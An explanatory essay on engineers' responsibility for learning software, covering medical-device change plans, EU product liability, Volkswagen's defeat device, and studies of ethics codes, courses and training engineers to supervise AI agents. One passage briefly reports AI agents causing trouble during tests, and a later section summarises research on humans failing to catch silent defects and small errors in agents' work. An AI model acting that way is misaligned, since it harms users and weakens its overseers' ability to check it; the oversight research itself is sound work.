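Suppose the maker of a program that looks for strokes in brain scans plans to retrain it on scans from more hospitals. Under the plan, the maker could release a new version only if it found at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans, with no more false alarms than before. The maker could not use the plan to turn the program into a tumour detector.

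This partly solves the problem of a licensed engineer having to put a seal on rules that do not exist yet. The FDA approves the limits and the tests instead, and it can refuse to authorize the device, which few engineers can do. Plans work best when a maker releases new versions one at a time. If a device kept learning separately in each hospital, the maker would have to find a way to test every copy. A fixed set of scans also becomes a poorer test if the patients change.

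Advance approval does not settle who pays if an approved change injures a patient. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that approval through the FDA's strictest process protects makers from many lawsuits under state law, but most AI devices reach the market through an easier process. Under the European directive, official permission does not protect a maker from liability unless complying with the law caused the defect.

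### What is left for the engineer

The directive makes manufacturers liable, along with other businesses such as importers and, in some cases, distributors. A self-employed programmer who sells an app counts as a manufacturer, but an engineer who writes the same code for a salary does not. A claimant need not show that any engineer was careless, and the company cannot avoid liability by showing that they were all careful. For injuries, this largely closes the responsibility gap that worried Matthias with respect to compensation, but it does not settle who, if anyone, deserves blame.

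Article 2 preserves national claims based on fault, so a victim might still sue a negligent engineer, though the employer usually has more money. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that incidents in which AI agents caused trouble during tests have revived interest in such a law. The product liability directive is little help with these incidents because it does not apply to a product that has neither reached the market nor gone into service.

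European lawmakers disagree about whether to revive the proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member of the European Parliament who said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative.

Even without personal liability, the directive may make managers more willing to listen to engineers. Suppose a company plans to sell 100,000 robot dogs, and a speed limit would add €2 to the cost of each, or €200,000 in all. Without the limit, the company expects five injuries costing €60,000 each, or €300,000. If families had to prove carelessness and only a third could do so, leaving out the limit would cost the company €100,000 in compensation. When the company must pay for all five injuries, adding the limit saves it €100,000 overall, which gives the engineer who wants the limit a financial argument for it.

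If the limit cost €4 per dog, however, the company would save money by letting five children get hurt. An engineer would still have a duty to the public, and she may have to argue for the limit without a financial case for it.

The directive's rules on evidence may help the engineer more. At Volkswagen, supervisors told engineers to destroy the document that explained the cheating software. Under the directive, if a court ordered a company to produce such a document and the company failed to do so, the court would presume that the product was defective. An engineer who records her doubts before a launch still cannot stop it, but her managers will know that an injured customer's lawyer may read them.

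## Whether ethics codes and courses change what engineers decide

Professional societies and universities try to influence engineers' decisions through codes of ethics and courses. The ACM says its code, which calls for "extraordinary care" over learning software, is "intended to serve as a basis for ethical decision making". McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested the code's effect on 63 students and 105 professional developers, and found no sign that it changed either group's answers (*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, 2018).

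### Eleven scenarios, with and without the code

The researchers asked each participant to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half only that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. Everyone then read the same 11 scenarios in random order and, for each one, chose one of two actions or "unsure".

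More than half the scenarios came from questions that programmers had posted on the website Stack Exchange, on subjects such as users' data and honesty to customers. One scenario resembled a dispute between two self-driving car companies, Waymo and Uber, over code that a Waymo engineer had taken home. Participants could either download data to a personal hard drive and continue working at home, or stay late at the office. Of the 63 students, 59 chose to stay late, as did 88 of the 105 professionals, so the ethics code had little room to improve their decisions.

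In another scenario, which resembled Volkswagen's emissions scandal, participants said whether they would write software to evade a test. The paper labels their answers only A and B, without saying which means yes, but only one reading fits its statement that no student who knew of the scandal would write the software.

| Group | Would write it | Unsure | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students shown the code | 5 of 29 (17%) | 1 | 23 |
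| Other students | 7 of 34 (21%) | 3 | 24 |
| Professionals shown the code | 21 of 49 (43%) | 1 | 27 |
| Other professionals | 21 of 56 (38%) | 3 | 32 |

Two in five professionals said they would write the software, about twice the share of students who said so. That is more alarming than the ethics code's failure to change their minds. Experienced developers may be more used to doing what an employer asks, or more honest about it.

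### How much the experiment could have missed

McNamara and colleagues compared the two conditions separately for each of 11 scenarios. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%, so they corrected for this with a stricter test. The widest gap among the professionals was in a scenario about intellectual property, where 71% of those shown the code gave one of the answers, compared with 50% of the others. This gap was not statistically significant after the correction.

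The researchers also checked whether the students had looked at the ethics code. Leaving out two who had barely looked at it did not change the results. For privacy reasons, the researchers did not track whether the professionals had looked at it.

Failing to find an effect does not show that there is none. In the Volkswagen scenario, the professionals who saw the code of ethics were about five percentage points more likely to write the software than those who did not. With groups of this size, that result is compatible with a true effect anywhere between a fall of 13 points and a rise of 24. A fall of 13 points would be a large benefit from a few minutes' reading.

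The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested whether the code adds anything to a general reminder. Some of the code's benefit may come from the reminder itself. McNamara and colleagues also point out that they measured what people said they would do. Several earlier experiments outside computing found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no difference. A code an employer enforces may well work better than one a developer reads once on a website.

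In NC State's *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018), Murphy-Hill said keeping the ACM code up to date was admirable, but asked what else the profession could do.

### The students who had heard of Volkswagen

One possible answer came from a follow-up question that let participants say whether they had recognised any news stories in the scenarios. Nobody mentioned Waymo, but 19 students and one professional mentioned Volkswagen. None of those 19 students would write the test-evading software, while 12 of the other 44 would. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 13 times in 1,000.

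McNamara and colleagues suggest that it may help developers to see how their own decisions resemble notorious ones, but the evidence is thin. In a review of the paper, Anandayuvaraj (2022) notes that the sample was small. The researchers also did not randomly assign which participants knew the news story. Students who follow such news may care more about ethics anyway, or may have recognised a question with a famous right answer. Students who know that an engineer went to prison over a defeat device have learned something useful, but the lesson may not extend beyond defeat devices.

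### Teaching through disasters

Engineering schools have long taught ethics with codes and famous failures. A typical case is the space shuttle Challenger. The evening before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke up the next day, killing all seven crew members. Students read the case alongside a code and discuss what the engineers owed the public and whether they did enough.

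Such cases are memorable and show how commercial pressure works, but students know from the start that the shuttle will be lost. Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework*, argue that judging a known action by its known consequences is a different skill from anticipating how an action will lead to its consequences.

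Learning software makes the second skill both harder and more important. Before Tay's release, its engineers could not point to an offensive post the way the shuttle's engineers could point to a part and a temperature, because Tay had not yet written one. The best-known cases also tend to involve a few people who see the danger clearly, whereas companies often split work on learning software among teams that each know too little to object.

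Courses also tend to include little about students' own future employers. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) examined computing-ethics syllabuses from the six universities that supplied most of its survey respondents. Several used industry scandals or discussed regulation, but only one treated students as future workers with moral responsibilities of their own.

### Four years of engineering school

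The rest of an engineering degree may teach ethics too, though not as its designers hoped. In *Trained to Disengage?*, Cech (2010) followed 245 students who began engineering degrees in 2003 at four American institutions: MIT, the University of Massachusetts Amherst, the women's college Smith, and Olin, which teaches only engineering. She asked them to rate how important various things were to a successful career, from 1 (very unimportant) to 5 (very important).

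| Importance to a successful career | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 |
| Understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 |

By the fourth year the students also cared a little less about improving society, helping people in need and being active in their communities, and noticeably less about promoting racial understanding.

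Of the items in the table, the one that seems closest to the content of an ethics course fell least, and understanding how people use machines fell most. That understanding matters a great deal to anyone designing a thermostat that copies its owner's habits. Students may learn that they are supposed to value professional responsibility while losing interest in the people they are responsible to.

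Cech also asked the students to rate, from 1 to 4, how much their programmes emphasised various subjects. In the third year, they gave the foundations of mathematics and science 3.76, ethical and social issues 2.95 and the policy implications of engineering 2.68. Those who had seen more emphasis on ethics, policy and the humanities in their first year lost less of their concern later.

She calls this relationship causal, but her data don't establish that. Her statistical models account for only about 4% to 6% of the differences in how much students changed, and students who care about ethics may notice it more in lectures. She had no comparison group studying other subjects, so part of the decline may have happened to people of that age whatever they studied. First-year students also started near the top of the career scale, so their answers had more room to fall than to rise.

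In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), Cech used a larger sample of 326 people and followed them until 18 months after graduation. She attributes the decline to a culture in which three beliefs are common: that "real" engineering should exclude political and social questions, that social skills are separate from technical ones and worth less, and that success depends only on talent and effort. An engineer who holds the first belief may think a question about frail parents and cold bedrooms falls outside engineering.

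UNC Charlotte's *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education*, a summary of the study, notes that students' beliefs varied little between the four institutions, despite the schools' very different histories and missions. Cech told NSPE that she had thought the beliefs might stay the same, and found the decline "kind of disconcerting". She didn't think engineers were cold-hearted. One remedy she proposes is bringing ethics into purely technical courses.

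### Philosophers in computing courses

Grosz, Grant and colleagues (2018) explain in *Embedded EthiCS* that even students committed to ethical reasoning quickly lost sight of it when they had a technical problem to solve. A separate ethics course cannot do much about that, so in 2017 Harvard began sending philosophers into its computing courses to teach ethics.

For each course, a philosopher and the computing lecturer choose an ethical problem from the technical material, and the philosopher teaches it in one or two class sessions. In the machine learning course, students discussed an employer whose hiring methods had a sound business reason but produced results that correlated with applicants' race. They then had to design a fairer hiring algorithm and defend it. In a course on designing interactive systems, students played developers who had to decide whether to make a website usable by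 people with disabilities, even if that meant working in their own time.

The pilot reached 14 courses in three semesters. Grosz and colleagues published survey results for nine of them. In each of the nine, at least 80% of the students who responded found the session interesting. The share who thought it had helped them think more clearly about the moral issues ranged from 60% in an introduction to AI to 100% in a course on data systems.

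These figures show that students welcomed the sessions, but not that they became better at anything, since nobody tested them beforehand or compared them with students who had no such session. Grosz and colleagues wanted to measure the effect over years, including later in graduates' careers, but did not yet have a way to do it.

In early 2021, Diane Horton and her colleagues at the University of Toronto ran a study with a comparison group, adding two ethics modules on COVID-19 contact tracing to a programming course. Each student argued for an assigned party, such as health professionals or people who put privacy first. *Notes on ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’*, a reader's summary of the study, reports the results as scores out of 42 on six questions about students' interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them.

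| Group | Students | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course with the modules | 217 | 28.1 | 32.4 |
| Another course without them | 624 | 27.9 | 28.2 |

Students who took the two short modules gained about four points more than the others, or roughly two thirds of a point on each question. That is a respectable gain for two short modules, but the university had not assigned students to the courses at random, and the groups differed. For example, 24% of the students with the modules were women, compared with 38% of the others. The students also rated themselves, so the study measured their confidence rather than their ability to recognise a problem.

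The Toronto team then tried several modules in different courses. Abdalla and colleagues report that the first module again produced a gain, but that extra modules in the same semester added nothing. They also report that scores fell between semesters and recovered after another module. The Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* concludes that a modest number of modules spread over a degree may be enough. The results could also mean that a module works like a reminder and wears off, in which case graduates would need reminders at work too.

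In a 2024 paper, the team studied students who had gone on to work placements. Horton told the University of Toronto that these students were "better able to identify ethical issues arising in their work". In the paper's abstract, the team makes a more cautious claim, based partly on the students' own reports, and calls for further assessment.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Foster-Hanson and colleagues came closer to testing what students notice. They compared 67 undergraduates at Princeton who had taken a semester of technology ethics with 315 who had not. Each student imagined developing four products, such as facial recognition software. The descriptions of two products stated the ethical concerns, and the other two left them out.

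The ethics students averaged 5.77 on a seven-point scale of how strongly they saw an ethical issue, and the others averaged 5.20. The ethics students also said they would rely more on deliberation and seek more information before deciding. They gave more weight to society's goals and less to the company's.

Foster-Hanson and colleagues report no significant difference between ethics students and other students in awareness of ethical problems that nobody had pointed out, the situation most like real work. The researchers suggest that the sample may have been too small, or that one course is not enough for students with little experience. The ethics students had chosen the course, so they may have differed from the start. The team had planned to compare scores from before and after the course, but only 33 students completed both surveys.

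*Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025), a survey of computing students, found that ethics teaching was associated with greater concern about technology's effects. It was less strongly associated with appreciating other people's perspectives and with social justice. The paper warns that courses may be teaching students to see ethical problems as technical puzzles.

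*Ethics Training Agents* (2026), which evaluated group role-play and discussion, reports the largest gains. Average scores rose by about 1.4 standard deviations for awareness of ethical issues and about 1.3 for reasoning about consequences. One engineering student said they usually went straight to the problem and the solution, so starting with the people affected felt new. But the study compared the same people before and after training, and people who have just discussed ethics will naturally mention it more. A harder test would check whether they still raise it some months later, in the middle of another task.

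### Training engineers to supervise AI agents

As AI agents write more software, engineers spend more time checking work they did not do. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (Alenezi, 2026) proposes rebuilding engineering degrees around this shift. Students would learn to state exactly what they want from an agent, decide what to delegate and check the results. Teachers would give them agents that make confident mistakes, and students could use more independent agents only after showing they could catch such errors. Every project would have a named person who answers for the outcome.

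Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, also want engineering degrees to cover ethics and working with AI agents. Neither paper tests its proposal. Alenezi says that nobody has yet tried the whole programme and that its benefits are "design intentions" rather than demonstrated effects.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people without such training who checked code written by an AI agent. They ran tests and inspected the output, but none of their checks could reveal a silent defect, a fault that gives no obvious sign. Their success varied a good deal from task to task, while their confidence hardly changed.

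In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that operates a computer. People who read a long record of its steps missed small errors with large effects. Concentrating on the steps gave them useful context but could also be a reason to trust the agent too much. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most experiments use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people supervise agents in real work.

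All this supports the case for training, but it is not evidence that training works. It also casts doubt on the usual way of evaluating ethics modules, which is to ask students how confident they feel. If confidence is such a poor predictor of whether a person has caught a fault in a program, it may also be a poor predictor of whether a student would catch an ethical problem.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Teachers could train half of a large class, chosen at random, and three months later give everyone the same program, written by an AI agent and containing a hidden fault. If 40% of the untrained students found the fault, the test would need about 95 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% among the trained students. Teachers could also hide an ethical problem, such as a feature that works well for most users but endangers a few.

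### Recognising a problem and giving reasons

Teachers of ethics can fairly object that experiments like the one with the ACM code record only which of two options people choose. Grosz and colleagues want students to identify ethical problems, reason about them and explain their position, rather than choose particular answers. A student might choose the same answer after a course as before it, but for much better reasons. She might also reject both options and ask who else had approved the plan. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that real decisions rarely come with only two choices.

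These skills have value even when they do not change the first decision. An engineer who can explain a danger clearly is more likely to persuade a manager, and can give a better account if something goes wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI's expert testers sensed that a model was slightly off but could not say what was wrong. Practice in turning a vague worry into a specific question might have helped them.

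But if courses teach people to recognise ethical problems, their students should be able to recognise ones that nobody has labelled. Foster-Hanson and colleagues tried to test this, partly by asking an open question and counting ethical words such as "fairness" and "bias" in the answers. The ethics students used more of these words, although a student can learn the vocabulary without learning to judge well.

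A better exercise would give students the specification for a learning thermostat and ask how many similar evenings should count as a habit. Markers who didn't know which students had taken the course could check which ones asked who else lived in the house. The public gains very little if students who notice the problem make the same choices as those who don't.

### Teaching engineers who cannot refuse

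At Volkswagen, the engineers recognised the problem and gave their reasons, but their superiors overruled them. More training in either skill would have made little difference to the engineers, though it might have made more difference to their superiors. The heads of engine development were presumably engineers too, and some of today's students will eventually hold similar posts. None of these evaluations followed students long enough to show whether a course affects how they use that power.

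Students do control where they apply for jobs, though. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, nearly all from universities that required some teaching in ethics. When respondents ranked six considerations in a job, pay came first and ethical concerns last. Some had applied to companies whose conduct conflicted with their stated concerns. When told of the conflict, only 55% of this group said they were now less likely to apply.

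Many of their explanations resemble those of the AI practitioners whom Orr and Davis interviewed. The respondents said that managers or lawmakers were responsible, that every large company did such things, or that somebody else would take the job. Others were short of money, including one who would accept "an internship from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless.

Abdalla and colleagues had no comparison group of students without ethics teaching, so their survey cannot show that the teaching failed. Ethics might have mattered even less to the students without it. A person can also care about ethics and still put paying the rent first. They therefore suggest practical help as well as better courses, such as support for graduates who take public-interest jobs, similar to the student loan forgiveness available to some American lawyers.

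Their most useful finding for a teacher may be that students underestimate one another's ethical concerns. Among final-year students and recent graduates, 30% were concerned about their work serving military purposes, but only 17% thought this was the usual view in their field. The gap was wider for companies that violate people's privacy: 22% were strongly concerned, but only 1% thought strong concern was usual in their field.

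An engineer who believes she is alone in her view has little reason to ask her colleagues what they think. A lecturer could correct that belief in five minutes by polling the class anonymously and showing the result. The poll would not give any of them the power to stop a product, but engineers need to know that they agree before they can refuse together.
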